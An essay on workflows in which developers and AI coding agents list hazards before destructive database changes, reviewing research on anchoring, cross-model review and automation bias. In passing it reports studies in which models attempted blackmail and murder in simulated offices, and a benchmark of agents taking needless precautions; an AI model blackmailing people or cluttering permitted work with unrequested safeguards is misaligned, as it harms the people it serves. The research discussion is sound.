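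Lu and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which the model wrote a whole plan and then reviewed it once against a checklist that included food and appliance safety. Foresight was far better at preventing ordinary mistakes, such as trying to pick something up with full hands. But irreversible failures remained in the same number of plans with either method, 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 14 for GPT-5.4. This is encouraging for pre-mortems, because asking what could go wrong with a finished plan is more like the checklist review than like predicting before every action.

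Two further results from GPT-5.4 help explain the improvement. Tracking the state of the kitchen without checking for hazards left latent failures almost unchanged, at 1.13 per plan compared with 1.11, while checking for hazards without tracking the state halved them to 0.55. When the model received feedback after every step, it made almost no ordinary mistakes but produced more latent failures, at 1.98 per plan, because the feedback didn't warn it about contamination. A developer who relies on an agent to notice errors as it works should expect it to miss silent data loss in the same way.

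In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a prompt that is closer to a hazard list. The model lists possible harms, analyses their consequences, and then answers within limits it has set to avoid those harms. On 2,652 harmful requests about finance, law and medicine, the prompt lowered the average harmfulness of three small models' answers from 3.22 to 2.19 on a scale of 1 to 5, as judged by other models. A prompt that only told the models to be safe lowered it to 2.62. In simulated offices where the model's goals conflicted with its employer's, the listing prompt reduced blackmail by 90% on average and attempts at murder by 44%.

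The gap between 2.62 and 2.19 fits Wang and colleagues' finding that warnings worked much better when they named the hazard and its consequence than when they restated a rule. But InvThink included no coding tasks, and in most of its tests the danger was apparent in the request. SIMMER's hazards also belonged to a few known types. Neither experiment required the model to discover that a harmless-looking instruction was dangerous because of something several files away, so the benefit for coding agents could be much smaller.

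### Facts outside the repository

The hazards a model will most predictably miss are those that depend on information it could not read, such as what the PocketOS token gave access to or the founder's letter about the legal hold.

An agent can also make a false statement because it lacks evidence. If it searches the repository for a column name and finds no code that reads the column, it may report that the column is unused, even though code outside the repository may read it. The agent should report what it searched, so that the developer can ask who else has access to the table.

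Some of these facts are easy to supply. An agent that can open the hosting provider's documentation may learn where the backups are stored, and a developer can paste in the relevant account settings. Pasting them is better than giving the agent a token for the hosting account, which would create a new hazard. *Think-Premortem* also asks for a list of the assumptions the plan depends on, for the user to verify. When the plan deletes data, this list may be more useful than the ranked hazards because it shows people what to check.

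### Needless precautions

A model that lists every conceivable danger may include all the real ones, but nobody can use such a list. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the related tendency to take precautions that a task doesn't need. It uses 200 pairs of coding tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ in a single fact. In one version, the repository or the instruction shows that a precaution is unnecessary, for example because an automated system already runs the tests. The other version removes or reverses that fact.

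Even when the fact was present, the eight models took needless precautions in between 11.2% of runs (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 58.7% (Claude Opus 5). Models that completed more tasks did not take needless precautions significantly more or less often. Twenty developers rated 800 successful runs without knowing which model had produced them. They gave runs with needless precautions an average of 2.58 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for the others, and would have accepted the work unchanged 38% of the time, compared with 78% for the others.

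The study measured what agents did, not what they listed, but an agent that guards against a risk the files have ruled out would probably list that risk too. The list would then need to be shortened without losing anything important. In ParanoiaEval, a clear limit helped most. The rate of needless precautions averaged 26.4% when the instruction set a limit, such as the number of times to repeat a check, and 78.5% when it did not. Evidence that someone else was responsible for the risk made almost no difference (20.9% compared with 21.8%).

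Published skills set very different limits on lists of hazards. *Pre-Mortem Analysis* asks for 8 to 12 causes and tells the agent not to filter them by likelihood at first. *Think-Premortem* puts the three to five most important hazards at the top, ranked by likelihood and impact, and moves the rest to a section at the end because people ignore registers with 40 entries. That reason seems right, but the ranking relies on the kind of judgment that models made poorly in SAFARI. For a destructive task, it would be safer to start with every hazard that could cause a permanent loss, however unlikely the model thinks it is, and put the recoverable ones at the end.

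Discouraging caution too much is also dangerous. ParanoiaEval counts a backup as needless if the user has already decided to accept the deletion. That makes sense when the user understands what the agent will delete. But a developer might accept the loss of some staging accounts without knowing that the agent's password also gives access to production. That developer has not accepted the loss of customer data, and a backup that ParanoiaEval would count as needless might save it.

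### A model checking its own plan

If an agent assumes while planning that the staging password works only in staging, it may well make the same assumption when it lists the hazards. Asking a different model might avoid this. Several studies from 2026 tested that remedy on code and documents, with mixed results, but none tested it on hazard lists.

The best support comes from *When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026), which used 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently generated by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by the original model in a fresh session plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. The original model and the outside models found partly different errors. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so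 some of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. The original model did better on code, and a lightweight outside model was no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

Starting a fresh session made little difference in Song's experiment. The same model scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the old one on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are correct. The difference was not significant. Teams often recommend a fresh session as an easy way to get some independence, and it may be worth using, but it shouldn't count as a second opinion.

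Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found that adding a second model can make results worse. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems, then review their own and each other's solutions without running the code.

| Writer | Alone | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
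| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Each figure is the share of problems that the final program solved. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's failed solutions but broke 13 correct ones, in some cases by replacing a working approach with a new one that failed. But GPT-5.5 considerably improved its own drafts, so self-review can be useful, as SIMMER's checklist results also suggest.

The harm in that experiment depended on a rule that the reviewer had to submit a final program, so any mistake it made replaced the original. That rule is easy to avoid. A second model that can only add hazards to a list can't break the plan directly, though it can still add false alarms and miss real hazards.

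AI reviewers miss many errors even when they can run tests. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that other agents had written for Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong ones, even at the highest effort setting in the study. The standard may be too strict, because the original issue may not have required what the stricter test checked for 32 of the 55. Two of the three authors work for a company that makes review gates, though this result does little to promote that product.

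For a change that could destroy data, a second model of similar ability seems worth its small cost, as long as it adds to the list of hazards and doesn't rewrite the plan. A much weaker model probably isn't worth it. Both models read the same files, though, so a misleading label can still mislead both.

### The model's list for the guesthouse company

Suppose the guesthouse company gives its agent the prompt above and the original request, but not the list from the meeting. The agent returns seven hazards.

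| Hazard and consequence | Evidence in the repository | On the people's list? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staging and production may share a password, so the purge could delete live customer data. | The deployment files for both systems read a secret with the same name. | Yes |
| A finance export may read the "unused" column, so dropping it could break a report. | An old migration gives an account called `finance_export` access to the bookings table. | Yes |
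| Deleting an account also deletes its bookings, so the purge would remove booking history. | The table definitions contain a cascade rule. | Yes |
| The migration cannot be reversed, because undoing it creates an empty column. | Earlier undo scripts recreate columns without their values. | Yes |
| The bookings table could stay locked for a long time, so nobody could make a booking. | The migration tool runs each migration as one transaction, which would hold the lock until the purge finished. | No |
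| Background workers could fail, because they would keep asking for the dropped column. | The workers load the table's structure when they start and keep it in memory. | No |
| A script that loads sample data for tests empties the tables first, so running the tests could wipe a real database. | The script is in the test folder and uses whichever database the configuration names. | No |

The first two entries are suspicions, because two secrets can have the same name but different values, and the finance account may have been out of use for years. The agent did well to look past the "staging" label, but somebody still has to ask the contractor about the password and the finance colleague about the spreadsheet. A rule that discards anything unknown could have removed both hazards from the list, and a reviewer who dismisses test code could have dropped the last entry.

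The sample-data script is the most serious of the three new hazards because it could do permanent damage. If the staging password also opens production, one wrong line in the configuration would be enough to empty the live tables. A locked table stops bookings only until the migration ends or someone cancels the migration, and restarting the workers fixes the stale structure. The people in the meeting had no reason to think of the script because nobody had mentioned running the tests, but an agent that has just changed a table will very likely run them.

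The agent also settled a question the meeting had left open. It traced the cascade rule through the table definitions and found that the rule reaches bookings but not invoices or messages. That kind of check takes a developer an hour and is easy to get wrong.

The agent's list leaves out two hazards from the people's list, the location of the backups and the legal hold, because the repository contains no information about either. The agent could see which accounts were inactive, but the former owner's account looked just like the others.

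## Deciding who goes first: how one list changes the next

The guesthouse company's people and its agent listed hazards without seeing each other's work. Together they named nine, and only four were on both lists. If one side had seen the other's list first, anchoring might have made the two lists more alike and left some of the nine off both.

The closest experimental evidence on whether that would happen comes from car repair, code review and medicine. The results differ on which order is better, partly because the experiments measured different things.

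### Missing items are hard to notice

A fault tree sorts the ways something can fail into branches. *Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012) describes experiments from 1978 with a tree for a car that won't start. Its branches included an insufficient battery charge, a defective fuel system and "all other problems". One group of experienced mechanics saw seven main branches and estimated how many of 100 imagined cases belonged to each. Another group did the same with a tree that left out three of those branches. Cars still fail for the missing reasons, so the second group should have assigned all of those cases to "all other problems".

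They moved too few. People were "quite insensitive" to what the tree left out, and mechanics made the same error as college students. The mechanics presumably knew the missing causes from their daily work, but the tree didn't bring them to mind.

In the same experiments, people thought a kind of failure was more important when its branch was split in two. An agent that describes table locks in three separate entries could therefore make locking look like the main danger of the change. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects, so asking the agent to explain each entry at greater length probably won't help developers notice missing entries.

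Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that availability, meaning how easily the missing causes came to mind, contributed most to this error. Ambiguity added to it when people could file a cause under more than one branch. For example, a developer might file the shared password under an existing entry about configuration and feel that the list already covers it. The study also tested whether people find a missing cause less credible because they trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. It varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and credibility accounted for none of the error.

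If Russo and Kolzow are right, a note at the top of the list saying that the model may have missed something will do little, because it only affects how much people trust the list. An empty row labelled "other" probably won't help much either, since it is like the branch that the mechanics underestimated. People need something that brings the missing hazard to mind, such as a question about backups or a colleague from another department.

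When the list comes from a machine, automation bias can add to the problem. In 1999 the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computerised aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed it even when other instruments showed it was wrong.

Medical researchers often measure the second kind of error because they can easily count the cases in which a doctor had the right answer, saw wrong advice and switched. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found rates of 6% to 11% across several specialties, and a meta-analysis in which faulty advice made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely. With a hazard list, though, omission is usually the more serious error. Developers who accept a false hazard waste an afternoon, but if they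 never think of a real one, nobody will know until the agent reaches it.

### Twenty-nine developers and a ready-made review

The nearest evidence from software is about code review. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 29 developers who had an average of 11 years' programming experience. The researchers took six small programs, each in a Java and a Python version, and planted 48 defects in them, ranging from duplicated code to faulty logic. The developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions: starting with no review, with a review by GPT-4, or with a review that listed every planted defect. Tufano and colleagues wrote the last kind themselves but told the developers it was automatic, to imitate a future tool that misses nothing.

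| Result | No review to start from | GPT-4's review | Review listing every planted defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted defects found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on (total) | 484 | 371 | 407 |

The developers kept most of the issues GPT-4 gave them. Tufano and colleagues put the average share at 89%, although their other averages, 7.1 issues kept out of 8.8, come to 81%. Developers who started from GPT-4's review wrote longer reviews than those who started from nothing, but they found no more of the planted defects. On average, GPT-4 had found 42% of these, and both groups ended up at 50%. One defect that GPT-4 missed was a converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3.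 The planted defects averaged 2.2, the extra issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's extra issues averaged 1.6.

Developers who started with GPT-4's review added about 4.7 issues of their own (the total minus the GPT-4 issues they kept), compared with 7.7 for those who started from nothing. Some of that drop is harmless, since nobody needs to write down a problem that is already listed. The overlap between reviewers is harder to dismiss. A single review covered about as many lines in every condition, but people who had read GPT-4's review tended to comment on the same lines as one another. For one program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, while three reviewers with GPT-4's help raised three.

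This loss of variety is probably the most important result for a planning meeting. A team invites the founder and someone from finance because they know different things. If everyone starts by reading the same list, four people may come up with no wider a range of hazards than two would.

Starting from a review didn't save time either, even when it listed every planted defect, because the developers had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. That work seems to have taken about as long as unaided reviewers spent searching, since total time was about the same in all conditions. Confidence was also about the same, even among developers who had all looked in the same places.

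GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would surely find more than 42% of such defects. The review that listed every planted defect gives some idea of the effect, since developers kept essentially all of its comments and so found nearly all the defects. But the programs were between 75 and 528 lines long, and every planted defect was somewhere in the file. A stronger model produces a better list, but this doesn't prompt people to look for things that no file contains. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the automatic review only after they have submitted their own.

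Developers may not welcome that advice. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, had ten people at the Swedish company WirelessCar review two real changes each. The model started one review with a summary and a list of possible problems, and only answered questions in the other. Participants generally preferred the model to go first, especially when a change was large or the code was unfamiliar. People who knew the code well were more inclined to keep control of the review.

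One of them worried about getting "a bit colored" by the model's suggestions and missing something else. That person suggested having the model summarize what the code does, then having the developer look for problems before asking the model for more. The study recorded what people liked but did not count the defects they found. People can easily like an order that makes them miss hazards, since they don't notice what they missed.

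### Direct comparisons of the two orders

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of order in *Who Goes First?*. They showed 19 veterinary radiologists X-rays of 40 dogs and asked them whether each of 33 possible findings was present. An AI tool flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Eleven of the radiologists saw the tool's output together with the image. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing the output and could then revise them.

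The radiologists' final diagnoses matched the tool's on 91% of findings when the tool went first and on 89% when the radiologists did. The gap looks small partly because most findings are absent in most dogs, so the diagnoses match on those by default. Of the findings the tool had flagged, radiologists reported 71% when they saw the flag from the start and 65% when they committed to their own diagnosis first.

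The clearest sign of anchoring comes from findings close to the threshold. When the tool's confidence was between 55% and 59%, it showed no flag, and radiologists who saw its output from the start reported the finding 20% of the time. When confidence was between 60% and 65%, the flag appeared and they reported the finding 48% of the time. Radiologists who made their own diagnosis before seeing the output reported it 25% and 40% of the time. A few points of confidence can't justify a jump from 20% to 48%, so the flag must account for much of it. A model that lists hazards also has a threshold, though a less visible one, and a hazard just below it doesn't appear on the list.

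Anchoring almost disappeared for findings that needed immediate care. When the tool flagged one of these, radiologists reported it 67% of the time if the tool went first and 65% if the radiologists did, compared with 76% and 65% for less urgent findings. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may put more effort into urgent findings, though they looked into this only after seeing the results. The result is reassuring about destructive changes only if developers can tell beforehand that a change is destructive.

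Still, the order made little difference to accuracy. Radiologists were right on 91% of findings when the tool went first and 90% when they went first, and they missed 16% and 17%, respectively, of the findings that were present. Following the tool more closely helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out.

The results of the best recent trial slightly favour the model going first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases based on real patients, and a version of GPT-4 set up to act as a diagnostic partner. Of these doctors, 27 could consult the model from the start. The other 43 first wrote their answers using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the model, and kept or revised their answers.

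The 43 doctors scored 75% before consulting the model, 82% when the model went second, and 85% when it went first. The three-point difference between the orders could easily be chance. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps in care, the part of the test that would affect a patient most, doctors did 8.9% better when the model went first, a statistically significant difference. They also took about a minute less per case, though this could also be chance.

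This is a point in favour of going model-first, but it depends on who knew more. GPT-4 alone scored between 87% and 90%, depending on the analysis, and the doctors did no better in either order, so a doctor gains by staying close to its answer. The radiologists' tool was also more accurate than they were, at 94%. In both studies, the AI received the same evidence as the people. A written case contains the patient's history, the examination and the test results, so there was no equivalent of a lawyer's letter that only the doctor had read.

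For the guesthouse company, anchoring on the agent's list would probably help with hazards in the code, such as the cascade rule, but do harm with hazards outside it, such as the location of the backups. Developers can't easily get one effect without the other if they read a single list that covers everything.

### Reading the list under a deadline

Developers often review a plan shortly before they want to run it. Rosbach and colleagues give some idea of how haste affects people's use of advice. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

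The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But some DNA tests depend on whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells. On that question, the AI's advice turned a right judgment into a wrong one 38 times in 560, or 7%, and a wrong one into a right one only 29 times. A team that measured only the average error would have missed this.

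There were 19 of these bad switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but the estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. The experts also relied more on the AI when they were short of time. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely).

Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, which may be a little harsh, since they acknowledge that moving about halfway towards good, independent advice is usually rational. More troublingly, the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though not as far. Those with more professional experience relied on it less, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more. A person's confidence after reading the agent's list is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete.

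Everyone in this study worked alone first, so it can't show which order is better. It does suggest that a team should not read the agent's list for the first time ten minutes before a release. If time is short, spending a few minutes writing silently before anyone opens the list seems better than reading it more carefully afterwards.

### The cost of committing first

People who have written down an answer can be reluctant to change it. The radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgments after seeing the tool's output, or 5% of those on which they and the tool disagreed. The tool was more accurate than they were, so they would have done better if they had followed its advice more often. They also found that advice less useful than the other radiologists did, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the tool.

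Fogliato and colleagues mention several possible reasons, including the effort of reopening a finished analysis and people's preference for evidence that confirms what they already believe. With hazard lists, the danger is that after a good pre-mortem, a team may glance at the agent's list and decide that the team has already covered everything.

The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial were far more willing to change their minds. After seeing the model's opinion, those who had gone first raised their score for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Fourteen of them gave the model only the required input, and all fourteen still changed something in their answers.

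Several things could explain the contrast, such as the model's greater ability or the doctors' interest in AI, since they had volunteered for the study. The task design probably mattered too. The doctors had to revise or confirm their answers, and the model usually set out where the two sides agreed and disagreed. By contrast, a radiologist who wanted to reconsider had to go back over 33 findings, most of them uncontroversial. The doctors' procedure would be easy to apply to hazards. Someone would have to accept each entry that only the agent listed, reject it with a reason, or name a person to check it.

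Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that make people think before they accept a machine's advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes four versions from earlier work. In the first, people see the AI's recommendation only if they ask for it. In the second, they make a decision before seeing the recommendation and then update it. In the third, they wait 30 seconds for the recommendation, and in the fourth, they see the AI's explanation without its recommendation. These designs have reduced over-reliance, but they can take more time and lower people's trust in the system. Results for deciding first are mixed. According to Fogliato and colleagues, one study with members of the public found small gains in accuracy, another found less reliance on bad advice, and their own earlier experiment found no difference between deciding before and after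 seeing the advice. In the study of radiologists, diagnosing first took no longer overall.

Le and colleagues then tested whether an AI could inform people without recommending anything. Participants judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Others saw only that evidence. The rest saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without a prediction. This last group made the most accurate decisions. When the AI was wrong, they also relied on it less than people who saw its prediction, although they were slightly more likely to go against it when it was right.

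A planning agent could do something similar by producing a page of facts about the change before the meeting, without naming any hazards. The page could list which tables the migration touches, which accounts have access to them, and which secrets have the same name in staging and production. This resembles the order that the WirelessCar developer proposed. It is not strictly human-first, because the model reads the code before people write, and it also hasn't been tested on hazards.

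The page would also have gaps. It could list every account with access to the bookings table and still leave out the spreadsheet, and readers might notice the omission no more than the mechanics noticed the missing branches. It seems safer for people to write down what they already know before reading even this page. A developer new to the codebase would gain the most from the page and probably has the fewest ideas of their own to lose by reading it first.

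### When the model reads the people's list

Everett and colleagues accidentally found what looks like reverse anchoring. In the workflow where doctors went first, the researchers instructed the model to complete its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration" of the doctor's answers. The person running the sessions read the transcripts and suspected that the model was not doing so.

The researchers then compared 58 cases, half from each workflow. Each doctor had named three likely diagnoses, and the model offered five. The model's list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses for the same case 3% of the time when the model had not seen any doctor's answers, and 48% of the time when the doctor's answers were in the prompt. For the recommended next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%.

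The sample is small, and the researchers thought of the comparison only after the trial had begun. A diagnosis that the model took from the doctor may also well be a good one that it would otherwise have left out. But the model could list only five diagnoses, so each one it took from the doctor used a place that could have gone to one of its own, and the doctor gained nothing from reading a diagnosis they had just written down. An agent that may list only ten hazards would face the same problem.

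Everett and colleagues connect the effect with sycophancy, the tendency of models to please their users, which can arise when training rewards answers that people like. The cause may be simpler, since a language model produces its output from all the text in its context, including text it has been told to ignore. The trial used a version of GPT-4, and newer models may follow an instruction to ignore text better. A team can avoid the problem in any case by leaving its list out of the prompt.

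A coding agent searches for context, so if the team saves its meeting notes in the repository or pastes them into the ticket, the agent may read them while exploring the change. The notes should stay somewhere it can't reach until it has finished its own list. If anyone has mentioned the hazards in an earlier conversation with the agent, it should also start in a fresh session. Song found that a fresh session hardly improved self-review, but it does reliably keep other people's text out of the context, which is the aim here.

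The agent should eventually see the people's list, however, because it contains facts that the agent has no other way to learn. Once the contractor has admitted that staging and production share a password, the agent can look for every script that uses it, including the one that empties tables. So it makes sense to run the agent twice. On the first run, it writes its own list from the original request and the repository. On the second, it also gets the people's list, and looks for places in the code where their hazards would do damage and for hazards on the two lists that make each other worse. The first run takes a few minutes of computing time, and it makes the human-first workflow effectively the same as having the people and the agent write their lists independently.

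The agent might still produce a narrower list on the second run, so the first list is worth keeping. Telling the agent to list only hazards that the people did not mention could help, but it would not fully solve the problem, because a model that has just read six entries about data loss may well look for a seventh of the same kind.

### From one right answer to a list

If the doctor and the model disagree about a diagnosis, at least one of them is usually wrong, and someone has to decide between them. But the legal hold and the table lock can both be real hazards, and the company can keep both on its list. This difference changes the value of having the person or the agent list hazards first.

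In diagnosis, people become more accurate when they move towards a better judge's answer, which largely explains why the results look respectable when the model goes first. But when people list hazards, agreeing with the agent doesn't improve coverage. If the founder agrees about the cascade rule, the list stays the same. She extends it only by contributing something the agent lacks, such as the lawyer's letter, and anchoring makes that less likely. The case for letting people write first is therefore stronger for hazards than the medical trials suggest.

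The main drawback of going first should also be smaller. A radiologist had to give up a diagnosis to accept the tool's advice, but a developer who accepts a hazard from the agent only has to spend time dealing with it. Developers don't have to admit that they were wrong, though they may still dismiss an entry too quickly, particularly if it resembles one of their own.

Neither medical comparison directly tested whether people could think of something unprompted. The radiologists' form named all 33 findings, so they didn't have to remember any, which may be why the order hardly affected how many they missed. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the task most like listing was to give evidence for and against each diagnosis. Scores on it differed between the two orders by less than half a point, far too little to count as evidence for either.

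The experiment with 29 developers is closer to the task because they had to find problems without a set of options to choose from. The fault-tree study comes closest to testing whether people notice that something is missing. Both suggest that people should write their own list of hazards before reading one. Neither involved a destructive change, and in both the list covered a small, closed subject. A real system has many more places where a hazard could be, so there is probably more for people to find on their own, and a greater risk that reading a list first will keep them from looking.

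A developer who takes over an unfamiliar system at short notice may have no hazards to write down, and loses little by reading the agent's list first. But the finance colleague doesn't need to understand the code to know which spreadsheet she opens every month, so the developer should ask her what she reads from the staging database before sending her the agent's list.

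## Merging the two lists and estimating what both missed

Someone at the guesthouse company now has to merge the people's six hazards and the agent's seven into one list that a plan can use, and could easily lose a hazard in the process. The overlap between the two lists is the company's only evidence of how many hazards both missed.

### How to merge

1. Freeze both lists. Save a copy of each before anyone compares them, along with the date, the prompt and the name of the model, and leave those copies alone afterwards.
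2. Match the entries. Two entries belong together if the same condition could cause the same loss. Keep both sets of evidence.
3. Carry over every unmatched entry. It stays on the list until someone disproves it and writes down how.
4. Record who found each hazard: the people, the agent or both.

The frozen copies matter because nobody can reconstruct them later. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety analysis, points out that two finished hazard tables can look identical even if one came from careful human reasoning and the other from people accepting what a model wrote. If the agent runs again after seeing the people's list, its additions need their own label because they are not independent of that list.

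Matching takes some judgment. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, had the same difficulty with inspections of requirements documents, where two inspectors could find one defect in different places and describe it differently. Two people removed the duplicates from the lists. At the guesthouse company, the people's entry about shared credentials clearly matches the agent's entry about two secrets with the same name. The script that loads sample data is harder to match because it could also leave the production database empty, so someone in a hurry might file it under the shared password.

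To decide whether two entries match, it helps to ask whether one fix would remove both hazards. A new production password would keep the purge out of production, but the script would still empty whichever database the configuration names, so those two entries should stay separate. When in doubt, it is safer not to match, because a wrong match can hide a hazard, while a duplicate only wastes a minute. A model can suggest the matches, but a person should approve each one and then count the rows. If the lists have six and seven entries and four pairs match, the merged list must have nine rows.

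The third step needs a standard for what disproves an entry. *The migration that was finished until a stranger looked*, an essay by a practitioner, illustrates one with an invented case in which an engineer's AI assistant has listed and replaced the calls it found to an outdated payments interface. The engineer gives a second assistant, from another vendor, the repository and the written plan but none of the first one's notes, and it makes its own inventory. It finds calls that the first assistant missed, in generated code and in code that assembles the call as it runs. It also reports some in a copied library, but withdraws that finding after the engineer objects that her company doesn't ship the library and the assistant checks. Each unresolved finding gets an owner and a note of the evidence that would settle it. An invented case can't show that the method works, but this kind of record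 is sensible for hazards too.

A search that finds nothing does not rule out a hazard. In November 2026, volunteers were shortening a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the programming language Lean. One of them removed eight definitions and lemmas because a text search had found no uses of them. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, report that the deletion broke the build and that a second change, three minutes after the deletion, restored six of the eight. The search had missed a use because the name came after a dot.

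The volunteers' working rule was roughly that anything no other file used could be removed. Takamatsu and colleagues checked the rule against the compiled code and found 454,574 items that no other file used, but 96.5% of them were used within their own file. A developer who wants to strike out the finance export because "nothing reads that column" is relying on the same kind of search.

### The merged list

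| Hazard and consequence | Listed by | What the team knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production shares the staging password, so the purge could delete live customer data. | Both | The contractor confirmed it. |
| A finance export reads the "unused" column, so dropping it breaks the monthly report. | Both | The finance colleague confirmed it. |
| A cascade rule deletes an account's bookings along with the account, so the purge would remove booking history. | Both | A developer has seen it happen. The agent found that it reaches bookings but not invoices or messages. |
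| The migration cannot be reversed, because undoing it creates an empty column. | Both | Earlier undo scripts work the same way. |
| The production backups sit on the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume destroys both. | People | The hosting provider's documentation confirms it. Open: is there another copy anywhere? |
| Some inactive accounts are under legal hold, so purging them in production would destroy records that the company must keep. | People | The founder has the letter. Open: exactly which accounts does it cover? |
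| The script that loads sample data empties the tables first, so running the tests could wipe a real database. | Agent | The code confirms it. Open: which database does the configuration name? |
| The bookings table could stay locked, so nobody could make a booking. | Agent | Open: how long does the purge take on a copy of the data? |
| Background workers could fail, because they would keep asking for the dropped column. | Agent | Open: does a deployment restart them? |

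If the company had kept only the hazards that both sides listed, it would have dropped the backups, the legal hold and the script from the list, though all three can lead to permanent loss. It would also have missed that, because of the shared password, a routine test run could destroy the records under legal hold without anyone purging an account. Seeing this required both lists, since the founder knew about the legal hold and the agent found the script.

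Agreement doesn't prove an entry either. The people and the agent both suspected the password, but the contractor's answer confirmed it.

### A mathematical model of the three workflows

Siddique has tried to calculate how many of the hazards each workflow would find. A person working alone finds each hazard with probability H, and the AI finds it with probability M. The "competence shadow" is what people fail to consider because they have read the AI's analysis first. The calculation divides it into three parts: people who start from the AI's list consider only 80% of the possible failures, spend only 30% of their effort looking for new ones, and keep only 70% of the hazards they find that the AI did not list. Multiplying these gives a = 0.168, or about 17% of what a person would otherwise find. Managers who see how fast the AI works may also cut the time for the analysis, so a further factor,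 t, reduces human coverage.

For model-first work with k reviewers, the expected coverage is

`M + (1 − M) × [1 − (1 − a × t × H)^k]`

The AI finds its share, and each reviewer has a much reduced chance of finding any hazard that it missed. For independent lists by k people and one AI, the coverage is

`1 − r × s − (1 − r) × (1 − H)^k × (1 − M)`

Here r is the degree of correlation between the lists and s is the probability of a shared blind spot. For human-first work by one person, it is

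`H + (1 − H) × c × (1 − v) × M`

where v is the strength of reverse anchoring and c is the share of the AI's additional hazards that the person accepts.

Siddique's example sets human coverage at 0.85 and the AI's at 0.65.

| Workflow | Calculation | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-first, one reviewer | 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Independent lists, three people | 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 | 0.88 |
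| Human-first, one person | 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 | 0.90 |

In these results, model-first work ends up 17 points below a person with no AI. That would be a strong case against model-first work if the parameters came from measurements, but Siddique describes them as illustrative and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The calculation can only show what follows from its assumptions, and it makes some errors in doing so.

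### Checking the calculation

Siddique also derives the share of hazards an AI must cover for model-first work to match a person working alone, and gives it as 0.74. The paper's formula, H(1 − at) / (1 − atH), gives 0.84. With an AI that covered 74% of the hazards, model-first work would cover only 76%. A team that used the 0.74 threshold could therefore approve an AI that makes its analysis worse.

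The figure for independent lists compares three people and an AI with one person. For one person and an AI, the formula gives 0.84, slightly less than the 0.85 that the person finds alone. That can't be right, because merging a second list never removes anything from the first. The formula sets aside 12% of hazards as shared blind spots, then applies the person's full 15% miss rate to most of the rest, so it counts some misses twice. If neither can find 12 of every 100 hazards, the person's 85 and the AI's 65 must all be among the other 88. If those overlap only by chance, the merged list contains about 87.

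The human-first formula leaves out shared blind spots, which largely explains its lead over independent lists. If neither people nor agents can find 12% of hazards, human-first work can't exceed 0.88 either. With the same correction it comes to about 0.86, so the difference between the two workflows is too small to matter.

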